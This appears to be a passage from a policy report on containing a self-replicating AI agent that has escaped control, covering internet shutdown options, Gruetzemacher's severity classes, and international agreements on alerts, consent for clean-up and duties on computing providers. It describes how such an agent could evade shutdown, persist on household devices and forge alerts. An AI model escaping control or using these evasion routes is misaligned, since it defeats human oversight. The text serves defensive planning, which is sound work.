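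Another option is to shut down the internet, but it has no central switch. Large network operators could withdraw the routes that direct traffic, but most of these operators are probably outside the United States. The root servers of the domain name system would probably be easier for the United States to reach, since nine of the twelve organisations that run them have headquarters there. But most lookups would continue for about a day after the servers were disabled, because other computers keep copies of the root records, and an agent could use numerical addresses instead of names. Cutting physical connections would mean dealing with more than a thousand exchange points, some 600 undersea cables (built or planned), satellites and private links. A shutdown would at best contain the agent, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

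The last option is a specialised AI tool. Vermeer describes "digital vermin" that would spread and use up the computing power the agent needs, and a hunter program that would find and delete copies of the agent. Both are speculative, and defenders could lose control of them too.

He concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable and that planning with other countries beforehand is essential. He deliberately left out more modest local measures, such as isolating part of a network or cutting power to a data centre, so his conclusion does not cover them. These measures are much closer to an ordinary takedown and need the help of whoever controls the site.

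### A scale for the response

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) tries to match the response to the severity of the incident. Defenders can handle a Class 0 incident with local measures, up to disrupting a single data centre. A Class 1 incident justifies significant restrictions on infrastructure, such as disconnecting networks or groups of data centres. Class 2 justifies widespread emergency shutdowns, including of power, and he reserves it for cases where humanity is about to lose control permanently.

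He also separates accidental from adversarial incidents. Accidental ones come from systems interacting too fast or too closely, as in a stock market crash driven by trading programs. He would handle these with circuit breakers, which cut connections automatically and are easy to reset. In adversarial incidents the AI works against human control, so he prefers deliberate steps of increasing severity, each kept in place until someone verifies that the threat is gone. An agent that its developer released by mistake could still count as adversarial, because the category depends on how the AI behaves.

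After containment, defenders must remove the agent before they reconnect anything, since dormant copies on household devices could restart it. He recognises that a swarm of fairly simple agents on such devices could be hard to eradicate, and that Class 1 measures work only on infrastructure the authorities can reach.

Gruetzemacher admits that the framework's largest gap is international. He leaves out detection, verification and most of how states would coordinate, although he says that no single country could manage a widely distributed incident without help or without violating others' sovereignty. His thresholds could also delay action too long against a quiet agent. He would take stronger measures once the incident has done roughly as much damage as the measures would, but an agent could be running in forty countries before it had caused much damage.

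### What states could agree in advance

**Agreed severity levels** would let an official in C understand an alert from A without a long argument over its meaning. The levels should depend on spread and control as well as harm, so that they catch a quiet agent. At the lowest level, for example, the developer can still stop the agent, and its government only has to report the incident. At the next level, copies are running in several countries and nobody can stop them all, so states exchange technical details and start removing copies. At the highest, copies are disabling essential services.

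Such a scale would be easy to write, but applying it requires reporting rules that some companies will resist. A rival might accept the scale because it commits nobody to a particular action, or refuse it because admitting to a serious incident reveals weaknesses in the rival's models or security. False alarms, like November's suspicion that superintelligence had caused a series of outages, would be most dangerous if declaring a level automatically triggered shutdowns. A declared level should therefore start checks and calls, and disconnection should require separate evidence.

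**Contact points that rehearse together** would make the US-China channel more useful than a phone number alone. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis occurs. Technical staff on both sides could send each other test alerts every few months, practise identifying the same program and record how long each step took. This would require a small permanent staff, translators and a secure line. Each side would gain a way to show that an attack was an accident, which could help prevent the kind of retaliation that RAND's participants considered. But each would also learn how quickly the other detects intrusions, which would be useful in an attack.

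A state could abuse the channel by sending a false alert to make a rival switch off something important. An agent could also try to forge an alert. The two sides should exchange cryptographic keys in person beforehand, and staff should confirm any request for drastic action by another route.

**Advance consent to defined clean-up measures** would let foreign teams, including A's, alter machines in C using methods C had approved beforehand. The consent could cover household devices but exclude hospitals and power plants, and permit a command that stops a program but not one that reads files. It could require A to send C the code and notify it before acting, and expire after a year unless C renewed it. A more cautious state could insist that its own team send the command, as states could in the PlugX clean-up.

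Consent can help even if some states refuse it. In the calculation'sca​se where 5% of new copies land in uncooperative jurisdictions, suppose that states hosting half of those copies consented and that this cut survival there to two days. The uncooperative share would fall to 2.5%, R would drop from 1.56 to about 0.92, and the agent would die out. The states most likely to agree are those that lack the staff to clean their own networks. China and Russia would probably refuse to let American code run on their citizens' devices, and the United States would surely refuse to let their code run on Americans' devices. They might still agree to run a removal command themselves after inspecting it.

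The agreement would require new domestic laws, testing on many kinds of device, and compensation when something breaks. A mistake could do enormous damage. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, even though their owners had chosen the product and the company knew it well. To keep governments from using the agreement against tools for avoiding censorship, it should name each program it covers and let C withdraw consent at once.

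**Duties on computing providers** may do the most to shorten survival times, because they replace a foreign request with a domestic order. A's emergency team would send its evidence to C's team, which would check it independently and issue an alert under C's law. Hosting companies would have a fixed time, perhaps a day, to isolate the matching machines and keep a copy for investigators. Isolation is better than deletion because the provider can reverse it if the alert was wrong. Internet providers would have a similar duty towards infected household devices.

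Providers would have to pay for staff at all hours, and small firms would need help doing so. Providers would also sometimes cut off innocent customers, who would need a quick appeal. A rival government could accept this arrangement more easily than advance consent, since no foreigner touches a machine on its territory and it keeps the final decision, but it would be suspicious of the motives. On 16 November 2026 the US restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. Chinese officials could reasonably wonder whether an American proposal to control who uses computing power was really about emergencies.

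Abuse is a greater danger at home, where a government that can order any server isolated within a day could use the same power against a newspaper or an opposition party. Requiring a court to review each order afterwards, and publishing the technical evidence once the emergency is over, would make such abuse harder in countries with independent courts but offer little protection elsewhere.
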